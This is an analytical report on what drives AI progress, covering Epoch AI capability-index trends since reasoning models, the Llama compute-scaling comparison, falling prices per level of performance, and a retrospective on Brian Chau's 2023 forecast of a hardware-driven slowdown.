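Faster chips account for about a seventh of the total. The division assumes that the algorithmic gains up to 2023 have continued and leaves out training after pretraining. The row for algorithms is the least certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and finds that this input causes 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips.

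### Capability sped up while compute growth did not

Growth in training compute doesn't seem to set the pace of AI progress, because progress has sped up since late 2024 while compute growth has stayed steady. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

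GPT-5 scores 150, about 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. So something other than the size of training runs must explain at least part of the acceleration.

Training compute may still contribute a lot. Comparing Meta's Llama models gives a rough idea of its effect, because models released together share most of their methods and differ mainly in size.

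| Models | Increase in training compute | Index score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama, 7 to 65 billion parameters | about 13 times | 96 to 110 | about 12 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | about 50 times | 115 to 129 | about 8 points |

At these rates, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 6 to 9 points. Compute growth could then explain the entire trend among models without reasoning, but not a gain of 14 points a year. Even 6 to 9 points is probably too high for the best current models, because the gain was smaller in the stronger family and better methods must also have contributed to the earlier trend. The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals spanning 17 to 18 points for the two smallest models in the table.

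For a developer with ten times the chips, 8 to 12 points would be a large gain. It equals 16 to 24 months of progress at the older rate, or 7 to 10 months at the current one.

Compute may also have contributed to the acceleration in ways that the fivefold figure doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that, within a few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more compute to answer each question. Longer reasoning needs more hardware after training has finished. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Parallel hardware could therefore be making models more useful even when it doesn't make their training runs larger.

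The acceleration is well supported in some areas. Epoch AI tested four measures by fitting curves to early data and checking how well they predicted later scores. Progress sped up on three of them, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then improvement two to three times as fast as before. All three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

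The timing of the change is less clear. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it happened in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

The index's scale is also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same improvement at every level. The essay adds that people choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the 2024 acceleration could partly be an artefact of measurement. Unequal intervals would weaken the comparison between 6 and 14 points a year, but not GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the index's leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard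 it expects of employees.

### The same quality at a lower price

Prices have fallen faster than capability has risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 each year.

The rate depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI had earlier found price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year and attributes it to cheaper hardware, economic forces such as competition, and better algorithms.

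Better chips explain only a modest part of the fall in price. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, the remaining fall, almost ninefold, has to come from smaller or more efficient models, better software, fuller use of chips and lower profit margins. Hardware's share may be somewhat larger, because performance per dollar doesn't capture improvements in memory and communication, which matter a great deal when a model generates text.

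A 13-fold fall in price gives customers the same answers for less money, not answers that are 13 times better. Similarly, an AlexNet-level classifier became nearly 500 times cheaper to train without becoming more accurate. Lower prices improve quality only when a developer uses the savings to do so, e.g. by letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts in reinforcement learning. A forecaster who adds falling prices to rising capability scores would also count some improvements twice, since a better algorithm can both lower prices and raise scores.

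### Chau's prediction of a slowdown

In 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Brian Chau argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that hardware would soon contribute much less to AI progress. The argument has three parts:

1. The switch from CPUs to GPUs, and then to chips and software made for machine learning, removed large inefficiencies. Developers can remove each of them only once. Chau thought they had already made the easy gains in kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation.
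2. Developers write fast kernels for operations that are already popular. A new kind of network starts out slow, which encourages small changes to existing designs.
3. Using more chips in parallel spreads the work without reducing it, so larger models cost more. Chau cited an estimate that training a model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. Even a million A100 GPUs would need more than two years for the larger one.

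Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or would soon slow, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%.

A reader replied that none of this showed a firm barrier. Chip performance per dollar had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades, and Chau's evidence of a hardware slowdown came from only four generations of GPUs. New network designs might be easier to parallelise, as transformers had been. AI programming assistants could write fast kernels for new designs, and companies would spend more if AI became profitable. The reader still thought a slowdown was possible, "perhaps even likely".

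Chau was largely right about software for existing chips. Utilisation has risen by a factor of only about 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates, which is too little to drive much growth in compute. He was also right that cost would become a more important constraint.

But companies were willing to pay far more than his argument allowed for. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Colossus 2 data centre alone has the peak speed of nearly 5 million A100s. If its chips were used as efficiently, it could complete Chau's two-year run in a little over five months. Hardware also improved more than he expected. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Since 2023, it has doubled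 every 1.7 years on average.

The predicted slowdown in AI progress has not happened. The best index score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and most of that gain came after the first reasoning models. METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistants, which supports the reader's point about them. Chau's forecast for 2043 can't be tested yet, but the trend he based it on has moved in the opposite direction.

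His argument about cost could still matter later. The reader's reply depended partly on higher spending, as does most of the growth since. Anthropic's compute spending is still rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and neither company can keep that up for long unless its revenue or investment rises similarly.
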